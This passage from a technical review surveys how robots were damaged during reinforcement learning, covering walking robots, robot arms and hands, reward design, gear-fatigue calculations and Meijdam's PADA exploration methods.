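Tangled cables were the more common reason to stop. These interventions were more frequent with Soft Actor-Critic than with SARSA(λ), though the robot also moved more with Soft Actor-Critic.

Exploration on the Open Ant was also much gentler than on Leo. SARSA(λ) chose from preset leg movements in which the hip turned at a steady rate and the knee followed a smooth curve, so even a random choice produced a smooth motion. Soft Actor-Critic could choose new target angles about eight times a second, but the software limited each knee to a 20-degree range and each hip to a 45-degree range. Leo's program, by contrast, could reverse a motor at full voltage 30 times a second. The Open Ant's record is therefore little evidence of what a reward for progress alone would do to a robot that explored as violently as Leo.

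The ant robot was also slow, crawling at 2 to 4 centimetres a second, while the best policy trained in simulation reached 23. The omitted-variable argument predicts damage once a program is good enough to gain more reward by letting the body's condition worsen, and this robot's program was probably not that good yet.

### What broke on the Open Ant, and the fixes

Most of the failures that Lupu and colleagues list happened while they were still developing the robot.

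| Part | What went wrong | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Feet | Repeated impacts wore holes in them | Added rubbery socks |
| Hip cover | Fractured under the stress of walking | Redesigned it with a stronger joint between the parts |
| Leg housings | Cracked under accumulated stress | Strengthened the joint between the parts |
| Outer shell | Cracked | Tightened the screws |
| Leg | Broke during a run, with a screw missing | Repaired it within 10 minutes |
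| Plastic-geared motors | Gears wore, and surplus glue got into a motor | Used metal-geared motors on the standard robot |
| Knee motors on the cheaper robot | Overheated | Used larger motors on the standard robot and added heat sinks |
| Power plug | Lost contact for moments at a time | Wired the power directly to the circuit board |
| Cables | Tangled around the legs | Paused and untangled them by hand |

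Several of these failures had more than one cause. The team thinks the cracks in the leg housings were probably related to the motor problems, but if the glue, a thread-locking adhesive that keeps screws from working loose, weakened the plastic, then part of that damage came from assembly.

A fault at the power plug took the most work to diagnose, and neither inspecting the gears nor counting falls would have revealed it. During long runs the motors briefly stopped communicating, and an oscilloscope showed that the supply voltage dipped each time. The team suspected that vibration from the learning robot was shaking the plug loose, and the dips stopped once they bypassed it.

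Lupu and colleagues say oversized motors made the robot tolerant of exploration. They assume that two legs carry the robot's weight at an angle of 45 degrees. Each leg supports about 5.9 newtons at a horizontal distance of about 11 centimetres from the knee, so the knee has to supply roughly 0.66 newton metres. The motor's nominal torque is 0.82 newton metres, about a quarter more than required. The paper's parts table lists a different version of the knee motor, so the real margin may differ. Lupu and colleagues warn that more complex robots could need much more effort.

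The cheaper robot is a check on that explanation, because it learned to walk in 80 minutes even though its knee motors were too weak for the job. Undersized motors evidently do not stop a robot from learning within that time. They cause heat and gear wear, which take longer to show.

### Rewards that made robots flip and dive

Two other teams saw a robot throw itself about because the movement earned reward. In *Automated Deep Reinforcement Learning Environment for Hardware of a Modular Legged Robot*, Ha, Kim and Yamane trained Disney's Snapbot, a small hexagonal robot with magnetically attached legs. With one to three legs fitted, it learned to row or crawl across a table-sized area. Each run took about three hours and covered 60 rounds of 32 two-second gait cycles. When the robot left an area of about 30 by 40 centimetres, a motorised lever automatically pulled it back by two cables.

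The reward combined distance, heading and a penalty for effort:

effort = −|a − q|²

Here a is the list of joint angles that the program commands, and q is the list of current angles. Ha and colleagues added the penalty to discourage uneven movement. It probably also protected the motors a little, because a motor of this kind usually pushes harder the further its joint is from the target.

In one trial with two legs, the robot began flipping itself upside down. The lever could not turn it back over, so the team stopped the run at round 35. They also describe a run in which a camera tracking error caused the robot to be rewarded for pointless flips, much as a false measurement had caused Leo to be rewarded for kicking its own torso. The camera followed two coloured markers on top of the robot, and when a flip hid them, the software miscalculated the robot's position. The paper does not make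 clear whether this was the same run.

The flips did no damage. Ha and colleagues warn that such unexpected behaviour could be very harmful for legged robots with a higher centre of mass, and suggest that learning on hardware may need cautious algorithms even if they learn more slowly. They mention slack in the joints as a source of noise, but do not say whether it grew over many hours of crawling.

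*A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) describes a larger robot that learned to dive onto its head because of a mistake in the reward formula. The robot was a Unitree A1, the same model of robot dog that overheated in Qian and colleagues' tests. The first reward used on the real robot measured speed in the direction the body was facing. When the robot pitched forwards, that direction pointed towards the floor, so falling counted as fast forward movement. The team changed the formula to count only the horizontal part of the speed.

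This is one of the clearest cases of reward-driven self-harm in the legged-robot papers. It was easy to fix because anyone watching could see the robot dive, and the correction needed no new sensor. An observer would have no such visible warning if a reward were causing the gears to wear out.

With the corrected reward, the A1 learned to walk in about 20 minutes, including an initial minute of random commands. Smith and colleagues trained it four times on flat ground and once each on a foam mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail, for a total of roughly 2 hours and 40 minutes. The reward included only a target speed and a small penalty for turning, with no term for damage.

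The team protected the robot by other means. They laid foam tiles on the laboratory floor and fitted the robot with a protective shell. They restricted each joint to a narrow range around a default pose, and changed that pose after early tests because the robot failed less often from the new one. An attempt ended once the body tilted by more than 30 degrees. According to the *walk in the park* project page, a separately learned controller then put the robot back on its feet, and a person lifted and turned it when it was about to leave the training area.

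The main text doesn't give the number of falls or mention any breakages, but it reports that the robot fell much less often on the mattress than on flat, solid ground.

### Two hundred falls in three hours

Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) counted their robot's falls in *Gait in Eight*. The robot, the HoneyBadger, weighs 12 kg and is 60 cm long. The title refers to eight minutes of raw training, or 20,000 decisions at 40 a second. The full sessions took 17 to 40 minutes because people had to pick the robot up after falls and turn it around at the edge of the area, and because safety stops interrupted the training.

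The team compared two ways of controlling the legs. In one, the policy sets target joint angles directly. In the other, a built-in rhythm makes the robot trot on the spot and the policy adjusts where each foot goes. The first run below used the Soft Actor-Critic learning algorithm, and the others used CrossQ, a variant that needs less computation.

| Task | Control method | Falls | Minutes | Top speed (m/s) |
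|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards, office | Joint angles, Soft Actor-Critic | 43 | 40 | 0.013 |
| Forwards, office | Joint angles | 15 | 25 | 0.85 |
| Forwards, office | Built-in rhythm | 38 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Forwards, cobblestones | Joint angles | 19 | 19 | 0.25 |
| Forwards, cobblestones | Built-in rhythm | 39 | 17 | 0.33 |
| All directions, cobblestones | Joint angles | 6 | 25 | none |
| All directions, cobblestones | Built-in rhythm | 43 | 33 | 0.25 forwards, 0.15 sideways |

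The robot fell 203 times in 189 minutes overall, slightly more than once a minute. Each row is a single run, so small differences mean little. In the run with only six falls, the robot failed to learn the task and mostly stood still, so the low count doesn't show that it learned more safely.

With the built-in rhythm, the robot never fell in simulation but fell at least 38 times in every run on the real hardware. Bohlinger and colleagues attribute many of these falls to their own safety triggers, which were meant to stop the robot from damaging itself. The triggers activated when, for example, a joint came close to its angle limit, and the rhythm often pushed the joints that far. Bohlinger and colleagues do not compare the harm from the falls with the harm that the triggers prevented.

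The reward included a penalty for torque. For walking forwards at a target speed, it was:

r = max(v − 0.1ω² − 10θ² − 0.0003τ², 0)

The speed score v is at most 1, ω is the rate of turning, θ is the tilt of the body in radians, and τ² is the sum of the squared joint torques. With all 12 joints at their nominal 9 newton metres, the torque penalty subtracts about 0.29. But the reward cannot drop below zero, and a tilt of about 18 degrees is enough to reduce it to zero. Beyond that angle, extra torque does not lower the immediate reward, so the penalty has no direct effect while the robot is falling and may be thrashing its legs. In simulation, the penalties together still halved the number of falls compared with a reward for speed alone.

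Bohlinger and colleagues note that falls can damage hardware but report no breakages. One reason may be that the HoneyBadger's motors turn only nine times for each turn of a joint, compared with 193 times in Leo. The resistance that a spinning motor adds at the joint grows with the square of this gear ratio, so the HoneyBadger's gear teeth take much less load than Leo's when a leg stops suddenly against the floor.

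### Broken knees in a robot that had finished learning

The best-documented gear damage after Leo was in robots that did no learning on hardware. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues trained policies in simulation at Google DeepMind and ran them on Robotis OP3s playing one-against-one soccer. The OP3 is a small humanoid, 51 cm tall and 3.5 kg, with 20 motors. Under the final policy, the robot walked at 0.57 metres a second, nearly three times as fast as with the hand-written walking program supplied for it.

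The knee gears broke under earlier policies. Haarnoja and colleagues found that energetic gaits and kicks often overstressed the knees when a foot hit the ground or the ball. In simulation, they added a penalty for torque peaks above 5 newton metres, which increased with each peak's height and duration. The simulated motors could produce at most 4.1 newton metres, so motor torque alone could not reach the threshold. The penalty therefore targeted impacts, which the energy penalty in Leo's reward had largely failed to penalise.

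They also added a reward for keeping the body upright, because the robots tended to lean forwards and fall. With both additions, the policies "rarely broke knee gears" and still played well. The policies had stopped learning before they ran on the robots, so trial and error on the hardware cannot have broken the knees. The original reward had favoured speed and left out the load on the joints, much as in the invented example of gaits A and B.

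This evidence is limited because the paper does not report how many gears broke before or after the change. The two additions were also made together, so fewer falls may account for part of the improvement. The paper describes the robots as inherently fragile but does not report whether the slower hand-written walk ever broke a gear, so weak hardware remains a partial explanation.

Even with the penalty, performance still declined quickly, mainly because the hip joints worked loose or the angle sensors lost their calibration, and the team had to service the robots regularly. They also fitted bumpers to the torso, laid rubber tiles on the pitch and modified the hips to spread the load. They replaced the hook-shaped forearms because these sometimes caught on the robot's own cables.

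### Humanoids that learned on hardware

Few teams have trained a humanoid directly on physical hardware. In *Towards Real Robot Learning in the Wild*, Bloesch, Humplik and colleagues (2022) taught a small biped to walk this way, using two robots in different places that shared their data. They describe human intervention as minimal.

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trains Robot*, explain that such experiments are rare because a humanoid easily loses its balance and may break, while a four-legged robot usually stays up even when its policy is still poor. Laboratories often hang humanoids from a fixed frame, which drags on the robot and limits where it can go. The team instead hung a 3.4 kg humanoid called ToddlerBot from a robot arm by four elastic ropes. The arm followed the robot's movements on a treadmill and moved down two centimetres during training to gradually reduce the support.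 When the robot leaned too far or pulled hard on the ropes, the arm lifted it so it could start again.

The humanoid started with a walking policy trained in simulation and doubled its speed after 20 minutes of practice. The program adjusted only a short list of numbers in the policy that described the robot's dynamics, which probably limited how wildly the robot could move. In a second task, the robot took 15 minutes to learn from scratch to swing its legs while hanging from ropes.

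Neither reward included a term for damage, and the main text reports no breakages. Hu and colleagues chose the robot partly because its motors could run for more than an hour without overheating. In a comparison where the arm hung low from the start, the robot often fell early in training and improved more slowly. The researchers did not train the robot without ropes, so the experiment cannot show how much damage the arm prevented.

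### Missing failures and incompatible counts

Published results make learning on hardware look safer than it is. The trials tend to come from the version of a robot that survived development. Lupu and colleagues had already reinforced the Open Ant when they ran most of their trials, and the broken knees at DeepMind came before the final soccer policy. The Leo team left runs with a damaged gearbox out of the learning curve. A laboratory whose robot breaks before it learns anything may not publish.

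Robots may have broken even when a paper mentions no breakages, and trials this short would be weak evidence of durability even if nothing broke. A robot that breaks once every two hours on average would have about a one in five chance of getting through the HoneyBadger's 189 minutes unharmed. For a robot as fragile as Leo, with 30 minutes between failures, the chance would be about one in 500. So if the HoneyBadger broke nothing, it was almost certainly sturdier than Leo, but it could still have been far too fragile to work for days.

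The available counts measure different things. Schuitema recorded Leo's time between failures. Bohlinger and colleagues counted falls, including those that their safety triggers caused, while Haarnoja and colleagues wrote only "often" and "rarely". The papers also lack a shared definition of a repair. Replacing a gearbox clearly counts as one, but one laboratory could classify tightening a loose hip as a repair and another as routine maintenance.

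The reports also count training time differently. One HoneyBadger run lasted either eight or 25 minutes, depending on whether the time spent picking the robot up counts. Smith and colleagues left out the time their A1 spent in the air when they plotted its progress. A comparable record would list the hours each robot spent moving and every part replaced or adjusted in that time, including during abandoned runs.

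## Case reports from robot arms and hands

A robot arm bolted to a table cannot fall, so it avoids the worst impacts of walking robots. Most of its damage comes from contact, which is unavoidable when picking up or turning objects. Some arms also train for months with little supervision, long enough for slow wear to show.

### How contact damages an arm or a hand

As on the Open Ant, the policy for an arm or hand often sets a target angle for each joint. A simple controller turns the target into a torque:

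torque = P × (target angle − current angle)

P is a fixed number that sets how stiffly the joint responds. If the targets would put the fingertips two centimetres below a tabletop, the arm stops at the surface, but the motors keep pressing because the gap between target and actual angle remains. A target twice as deep roughly doubles the force, up to the motors' limit. The same thing happens when a finger jams against a stuck object or another finger. An observer may notice nothing wrong because nothing moves, but the current heats the motor and its wiring.

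Hands are especially vulnerable because their motors have to be small. *EyeSight Hand* (2024), a paper on a new hand design, explains that the small, highly geared motors in many robot fingers tend to overheat under continuous load. The gearing also makes a finger hard to push from outside, so a blow is more likely to break it than to move it aside. Other designs avoid heavy motors in the fingers by putting them in the base of the hand and pulling the fingers with cords called tendons, but the tendons can snap.

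### Worn fingers on Google's grasping arms

*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016) describes 14 Google robot arms that practised picking household and office objects out of metal bins. Each arm had seven joints and a slightly flexible two-finger gripper. Over two months, with 6 to 14 arms running at a time, they made about 800,000 attempts, an average of about 57,000 per arm. About half of the attempts used random commands. The others used the latest version of a network that predicted whether a grasp would succeed. The team retrained this network four times during the two months.

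By the end, the grippers had worn unevenly, and photographs show clear differences in their shape. The team saw some benefit in this variety, because a network trained on slightly different grippers should cope better with small hardware differences.

A later measurement suggests that this tolerance was limited. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021), a review of experience with Google's robots, reports that the best policy from the grasping project was sensitive to finger wear. Its performance consistently dropped by 5% in as few as 800 grasps on a single arm. The average arm had made about 70 times that many attempts during data collection.

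Wear this fast also makes it harder to compare policies. If a laboratory tests policy A for 800 grasps and then policy B on the same arm, B may look worse only because the arm's fingers are more worn by then. The review recommends A/B testing, which compares the policies under matching conditions.

Fingers rub against objects in any grasp, so random exploration is probably not the main cause of this wear. The success rate rose from 10–20% at the start to around 70% at the end, so the trained network may even have worn the fingers more per attempt than random commands did. Meijdam would class this wear as stress from the task itself. A penalty could encourage a lighter grip, but cheap replaceable fingertips seem more practical.

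### Force limits and human help

Google's arms could run for so long partly because the researchers restricted how the arms could move. In the grasping experiments that *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* reviews, the program generated many candidate movements before choosing one. It first used a geometric model of the arm and its surroundings to discard any that left the space above the bin or that the joints could not safely make. The researchers could also limit the arm's speed.

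A geometric model cannot protect the arm from objects it leaves out, such as the clutter in the bin. For these, the review recommends a force sensor at the end of the arm that stops the motion when it detects an impact. Ending the movement early reduces the harm from each collision, but the stop carries no penalty of its own, so training does little to discourage further collisions unless the interruption makes the grasp fail.

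The amount of human help varied with the task. In the 2016 experiment, people only switched the system on and changed the objects in the bins. In later grasping experiments, seven arms ran day and night with one operator. In most robot-learning experiments up to 2021, one person watched one robot and stood ready to stop it or reset the scene.

In an extreme example from the review, an arm learned to hit a puck with a hockey stick, and somebody had to bring the puck back after each shot. In another experiment, people carried a legged robot back to its starting point whenever it reached the end of a five-metre area. Both experiments stopped when the people doing the resets began to feel back pain, after a few hours of data and fewer than 1,000 trials. Tasks that need frequent resets can therefore make hardware look more durable than it is, because the experiments may end before the hardware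 wears out.

### Twenty-nine broken motors in 14,000 hours

The best count of breakages during on-robot training comes from *ROBEL* (Ahn, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced two cheap robots designed to withstand trial-and-error learning. D'Claw, a hand with three identical fingers and nine motors, costs about $3,500 and takes four hours to build. D'Kitty is a four-legged robot with 12 motors. Two laboratories built and used the robots and recorded approximate totals, including breakages, over 12 months.

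| | Site A | Site B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of training | 9,000 | 5,000 | 14,000 |
| Motors bought | 150 | 40 | 190 |
| Motors broken | 19 | 10 | 29 |
| Hours of training per broken motor | 474 | 500 | 483 |

The last row is calculated from the others. Motors broke at nearly the same rate per hour of training at both sites. Site B lost a larger share of the motors it purchased, a quarter compared with about an eighth at site A, because site A had bought more motors for each hour it trained.

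Ahn and colleagues do not separate the breakages by robot. They include failures from development, and describe the finished design as much more reliable. Apart from the motors, the most common maintenance was tightening screws. The team thinks vibration from repeated collisions had loosened them.

Leo, which used the same brand of motor, broke down about every 30 minutes. The ROBEL robots trained almost a thousand times longer per broken motor. This comparison is crude, because a hand on a fixed base doesn't fall or carry its own weight, and the motor models may differ. D'Claw's program also chose joint positions ten times a second, whereas Leo's switched voltages 30 times a second. Still, the ROBEL record is strong evidence that learning on hardware need not destroy geared motors within minutes or even days.

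The hardware lasted even though the learned behaviour was not gentle. Ahn and colleagues used two learning algorithms to train D'Claw to turn an object at a steady rate. Both policies solved the task, but the researchers counted many times when joints came close to the ends of their range or exceeded limits on speed and current. The motors may have survived because these limits left a margin before damage, or because the damage had not yet built up.

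### Breaking tendons in OpenAI's hand

In the next two cases, the policies had learned entirely in simulation, so learning on hardware cannot have caused the damage. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a policy to turn a block in the palm of a Shadow Dexterous Hand. The hand has five fingers and 24 joints, and 20 motors in its base drive the joints through 40 tendons. The policy trained on about 100 years of simulated experience before the team tested it on the physical hand.

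The hand broke so often during these tests that the team called breakage one of its key challenges. Repairs took time and often changed how the hand behaved, so the researchers had to collect their results in separate periods. When comparing five policies, they alternated between the policies in case the hand's condition changed partway through.

The joint that tilts the wrist up and down broke most often, probably because it carries the largest load. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a policy with this joint locked. On the physical hand, the median number of successful rotations in a row rose from 13 to 28.5. In simulation, the two versions performed almost equally, averaging 44.2 with the wrist locked and 43.4 with it free, out of a maximum of 50.

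The trained policy gained almost nothing from moving the wrist, its most fragile joint, so this result does not fit the simplest version of the omitted-variable argument, in which a robot sacrifices its body to gain reward. The policy probably used the wrist because nothing in the reward discouraged it, and a small penalty on wrist movement might have reduced performance only slightly. But the wrist did help during training. The team had trouble training the locked version from scratch and had to start from a policy trained with the wrist free. The paper compares scores, not breakages, so it does not show that locking the joint made the hand last longer.

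A year later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, used an improved version of the hand for a harder task. They fitted a wider pulley at the wrist, which reduced the tendon tension needed for a given torque, and the wrist tendon's mean time between failures more than tripled. Better tensioners, which keep the tendons tight, made the finger tendons last about five to ten times as long.

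The team also capped each motor's torque at the lowest limit that still let the hand reliably reach the commanded positions. Manually tuned limits prevented breakages better than the team's automated methods. A new monitoring system detected problems such as tendon breakage as they happened, so that the researchers would not mistake a damaged hand for a bad policy.

The reward had the same form in both years, with no penalty for wear, so the longer tendon life is good evidence that weak parts caused much of the trouble in 2018. The exact share is unclear because the task, the policies and possibly the torque limits changed along with the parts. Akkaya and colleagues report only relative lifetimes, so a tendon that lasts ten times as long may still break too often for everyday use.

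### Smoke from an Allegro Hand

*DeXtreme* (Handa, Allshire and colleagues, 2022), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, set a similar task for the Allegro Hand, which has four fingers and 16 motor-driven joints and costs about a tenth as much as the Shadow Hand. The policy again learned only in simulation. The weak points this time were the flat ribbon cables connecting the finger joints, which could burn after aggressive movements or heavy use. During one test, smoke came out of the hand.

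The team replaced cables, tightened screws and rested the hand for a few hours after every 10 to 15 trials. A trial ended when the hand dropped the cube or left it stuck for more than 80 seconds. The team also used hot glue to hold the cable ends in their connectors.

Handa and colleagues smoothed the policy's commands to protect the hand. Thirty times a second, the joint targets moved 10% of the way towards the latest command, so they took about 0.7 seconds to cover 90% of a sudden change. The 15% setting used at the end of training would have taken about 0.5 seconds. The team chose the slower setting on the real hand to avoid breaking it or burning its cables, but the hand was still fragile and its cables needed regular replacement.

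In most of the trials, the thumb had a loose wire at one joint. The team kept making temporary repairs because a proper repair took too long. The policies still turned the cube many times in a row. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a hand is undamaged, although the performance of Google's grasping arms did fall measurably after a few hundred grasps.

Handa and colleagues present these observations as practical advice and say they did not test them rigorously. They do not distinguish damage caused by rough movements from damage that any long use would cause.

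### What the rewards counted

None of these rewards included force, heat or wear directly, though two of them discouraged fast movement.

| Robot and task | Policy at the time of the damage | What the reward counted |
|---|---|---|
| Google arms, grasping | Learning | 1 for a successful grasp, 0 otherwise |
| D'Claw, turning an object | Learning | Closeness to the goal, with penalties for joint speed and for leaving a default pose |
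| Shadow Hand, turning a block or solving a Rubik's Cube | Finished learning | Progress towards the goal, +5 for reaching it and −20 for a drop |
| Allegro Hand, turning a cube | Finished learning | Closeness to the goal, +250 for reaching it, with penalties for large commands, sudden changes and joint speed |

The speed penalties were also small compared with the rewards for success. D'Claw could receive up to 60 points per step for holding the object near its goal, but lost only 6 points for a combined joint speed of 6 radians per second.

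A penalty on movement can also miss the most harmful moments. When a finger presses on a stuck cube, its joints barely move, so a penalty on joint speed is close to zero. If the command stays the same, the penalty for sudden changes is zero too, although the motor may be drawing a large current. The Allegro Hand's reward included a small penalty for large commands, but the size of a command is not the same as the force it produces. Handa and colleagues saw something similar when they put high-friction tape on the palm. The cube stuck, and the fingers pushed at it aggressively until the team removed the tape. They do not say whether this burned any cables.

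Heat would have been easier to account for than gear wear, at least on D'Claw. Its motors can report both current and temperature, but the program's inputs and its reward for turning an object included neither. Penalizing the square of the current would have directly discouraged heating.

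## Experiments that measured gear fatigue and falls

Two studies at Delft tried to quantify how much of a robot's wear comes from exploration, which case reports can't show because random commands, falls and the task itself all load the same parts at once. Meijdam calculated how much each command wears a gear and checked the calculation on real motors. Koryakovskiy and colleagues then used the calculation to compare nine ways of choosing actions on a simulated Leo, and also counted the falls.

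### From a torque reversal to a broken tooth

Meijdam asked whether a robot could learn as well without its random early motions, the one source of stress that seemed avoidable. To answer this, Meijdam needed a way to predict how long a gear would last under a given series of commands.

The calculation starts with the knock that follows a change in the sign of the torque. At full torque on Meijdam's test rig, the torque in the gears peaks at about 8.4 newton metres. Four steps lead from there to the life of the gear:

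1. Dividing the torque by the radius of the gear gives the force on a tooth. The last gear in the motor is 18.5 mm across, so the force is about 910 newtons.
2. Dividing the force by the size of the tooth, and multiplying by standard corrections for its shape, gives the stress at its base. This comes to about 3,000 megapascals.
3. Fatigue curves describe loads that push and pull equally hard, but a knock only pushes. A standard conversion divides the peak stress by √2, which leaves about 2,100 megapascals.
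4. The fatigue curve for the alloy turns this stress into a number of knocks:

N = ½ (σ/4402)^(−1/0.262)

Here σ is the converted stress in megapascals, and N is the number of such knocks a tooth can take. At full torque, N is about 8.

Each knock adds 1/(45N) to the fatigue sum J, and the gear should fail when J reaches 1. At full torque, that takes about 375 knocks. If the motor reverses at a third of its full torque, each knock adds about 1/24 as much to J, and the gear should survive nearly 9,000 knocks. A program can therefore make a gear last longer by passing through low voltages whenever it reverses the motor, even if it reverses it just as often.

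### Five gearboxes on a test bench

To check the prediction, Meijdam tested Dynamixel RX-28 motors, the type in Leo's joints, with a 500-gram weight mounted 12 cm from the shaft. This load had about the same inertia as one of Leo's legs with the knee bent. Twenty times a second, the motor received one of seven voltages between full reverse and full forward.

Three gearboxes received a voltage picked at random from all seven levels each time. The other two received a smoother signal, in which the voltage could only stay the same or move one level up or down.

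| Commands | Predicted life, simple formula | Predicted life, including the limb's inertia | Measured life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the seven voltages | 99 s | 298 s | 11,220 s, 11,940 s and 13,380 s |
| At most one level up or down | 9,769 s | 25,934 s | Still working at 61,620 s and 62,280 s |

The random commands broke a gearbox after about 3 hours and 20 minutes on average. Both gearboxes given the smoother commands were still working after 17 hours, when Meijdam stopped the tests. The tests therefore show that smoother commands made the gears last at least five times as long, but not whether they would last roughly 90 to 100 times as long, as the formulas predicted.

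The predicted lifetimes were far too short, probably in part because the calculation overstates the load. It gives a stress of 3,000 megapascals at the base of a tooth, but an aluminium alloy of this kind breaks outright at less than 600. The fatigue curve is so steep that overstating the torque by a factor of 2.6 makes the predicted life 40 times too short, which is about the error in the better prediction.

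The motor temperatures point to one source of the error. The motors settled at about 75 °C with random commands, close to their 80 °C limit, but at about 55 °C with the smoother signal. The smoother signal swung the weight in wider, slower arcs, and a turning motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply, which reduces the current and therefore the heat. The calculation left out this effect because it assumed that the motor barely turns, in which case both signals would have drawn about the same power.

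The test also undermined the reasoning behind the calculation. Meijdam had singled out the knocks on the assumption that foam padding prevented damage from falls. But the gears on the bench lasted about 40 times as long as Leo's, even though the bench's higher voltage and two and a half times stiffer joint should have worn them out faster. Leo's program did change the voltage more often, 30 times a second compared with 20 on the bench. The result again suggests that falls and hard footsteps damaged Leo's gears.

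### The limit on changing commands, and the 108-fold figure

A simple filter can smooth commands by moving the voltage only part of the way towards each new one. But the filter violates the Markov property, as Leo's soft couplings did, because a command's effect then also depends on the previous voltage. Adding that voltage to the program's inputs restores the property but gives the program more situations to learn about.

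Meijdam proposed PADA ("previous action-dependent action"), a method that avoids both problems. The program still chooses an actual voltage, but only from the last one used and its two neighbours. This cuts the possible combinations for Leo's three motors from 343 to at most 27 at each decision. A motor needs six decisions, or a fifth of a second, to go from full forward to full reverse.

Meijdam compared PADA with four other ways of smoothing the commands, on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up and balance. Only PADA and the plain filter met the standard for learning performance, and each only doubled the predicted life of the gears. The standard was fairly loose, requiring 95% confidence that the final score and the learning speed were less than a third worse than with ordinary learning. On a small physical pendulum, PADA learned significantly faster than the ordinary program. That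 experiment tested only learning, because the predicted gear life was over two years even without smoothing.

The largest improvement came in a simulation of Leo learning to walk, where the predicted mean time between failures rose by a factor of 108, from 362 seconds to about 39,000 seconds (nearly 11 hours). After about two hours, Meijdam switched the program back to ordinary learning for another two hours. The robot that had used PADA ended up walking about as well as one that had used ordinary learning throughout, but a robot that had used a filter strong enough to give the same gear life did not walk as well.

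The factor of 108 covers only the start of learning. Meijdam calculated each lifetime from the first 1,200 commands (40 seconds on Leo) and assumed that wear would continue at that rate. The factor also leaves out the two hours after the switch, when the limit no longer protected the gears. By the same kind of calculation, Koryakovskiy and colleagues later found that walking policies from ordinary learning would break a gear about every 12 minutes. At that rate, about ten gears would break in the two hours after the switch.

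Meijdam found no significant difference in how often the simulated robot fell under the different methods. With PADA, it seemed to fall less often than with ordinary learning after about the first 40 minutes, but more often than with the filter once fully random commands returned. Meijdam attributes this later increase to the robot never having learned to recover from such commands. Each method had only 15 simulated runs, which could easily be too few to detect a real difference.

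### Nine ways of choosing actions

Koryakovskiy and colleagues ran a larger comparison, simulating 50 runs for each of nine methods. Each run lasted about 30,000 seconds, or a little over eight hours. Within a run, each attempt ended after 25 seconds or when the robot fell, and the next began from a slightly different pose. The reward encouraged fast walking and low energy use.

Greedy never explores, and ε-greedy picks a random action 5% of the time. PADA changes the voltage by at most one level per decision, even when it picks at random, and PADA-2 changes it by at most two.

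Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise (OU) works differently. It adds a slowly drifting push to every greedy action:

nₖ = nₖ₋₁ + θ(μ − nₖ₋₁) + σgₖ

command = greedy action + C·nₖ

Here nₖ is the noise at decision k, and gₖ is a fresh random number from a bell curve. The constant σ sets how far the noise moves at each decision, θ sets how strongly it returns to its long-run average μ, and C converts the noise to volts. With the study's settings, the noise typically changes by about 0.2 volts from one decision to the next. If nothing resets it, it can build up to around 5 volts, almost half of the maximum, and keep pushing in the same direction for many seconds. The OU-PADA method adds this noise to the best action that PADA allows.

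The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals. The fatigue column is also the predicted number of worn-out gears per run, because a gear fails each time J grows by 1. The next column gives the gear life for the finished policy with exploration switched off.

| Method | Fatigue J | Predicted gear life after learning (min) | Falls | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 68.7 ± 34.0 | 12.7 ± 8.9 | 1,984 ± 241 | 1,908 ± 193 |
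| ε-greedy | 79.1 ± 21.2 | 11.7 ± 4.7 | 3,529 ± 351 | 2,109 ± 122 |
| PADA | 1.9 ± 1.1 | 699 ± 357 | 5,099 ± 399 | 1,824 ± 180 |
| PADA-2 | 4.9 ± 1.0 | 166 ± 57 | 2,962 ± 206 | 1,930 ± 150 |
| OU | 58.3 ± 2.3 | 54 ± 27 | 15,919 ± 144 | 3,501 ± 110 |
| OU-PADA | 2.9 ± 2.7 | 1,292 ± 855 | 12,435 ± 227 | 2,811 ± 174 |

Two sentences in the paper conflict with these results. In one, Koryakovskiy and colleagues write that PADA "dramatically reduces the MTBF", but they must mean "increases". The same mistake appears at the end of Meijdam's thesis. In the other sentence, they write that OU-PADA had almost as few falls as Greedy, although it had more than six times as many. They probably meant ε-OU, which adds the drifting noise to only 5% of actions and led to 2,098 falls.

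### Saving the gears cost more falls

PADA cut gear fatigue to about a fortieth of the ε-greedy level, but the robot fell 44% more often than with ε-greedy and more than two and a half times as often as with Greedy. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that catching a fall can require a sudden reversal, which PADA forbids. The results for PADA-2 fit this explanation. It lets the voltage change twice as fast, which cut the number of falls from 5,099 to 2,962 but raised fatigue from 1.9 to 4.9.

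None of the nine methods had both the least gear fatigue and the fewest falls, but reducing fatigue did not always increase falls. PADA-2 had about a sixteenth of the fatigue of ε-greedy and somewhat fewer falls. Adding the PADA limit to OU noise also reduced both. Lower fatigue came with more falls when the limit was very tight, or when the comparison was with a method that already had few falls.

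Compared with Greedy, PADA-2 saved about 64 gears per run but caused about 980 more falls. If these figures are right, PADA-2 is the better choice when replacing a gear is worse than about 15 falls. But if the calculation overstates wear by a factor of 40, as it did on the test bench, PADA-2 saved fewer than two gears, with about 600 extra falls for each gear saved. On a robot like Leo, that could easily be a bad trade, especially since falls may also break gears.

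Koryakovskiy and colleagues recommend PADA, PADA-2 or OU-PADA for robots that can survive falls but have weak gears, and they put Leo in this group. For robots that would be badly damaged by falls, they recommend Greedy, ε-OU or one of two similar methods. They advise against ε-greedy on any physical robot, because ε-OU had 40% fewer falls with no clear disadvantage. Their advice for Leo is questionable because it is based on a measure of gear damage that leaves out falls, and Meijdam's bench test suggests that falls or footsteps harmed Leo's gears more than random reversals did.

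### Rough commands without exploration noise

Greedy action selection adds no random actions, but the predicted gear life at the start of learning was 4.4 minutes, the same as with ε-greedy. This fits Meijdam's explanation that the erratic early commands come from the random initial estimates.

The random actions had a much larger effect on falls. The simulated robot fell 78% more often with ε-greedy than with Greedy. If gears on a real robot break because of falls, random exploration could still be an important cause of gear damage in a way that J does not measure.

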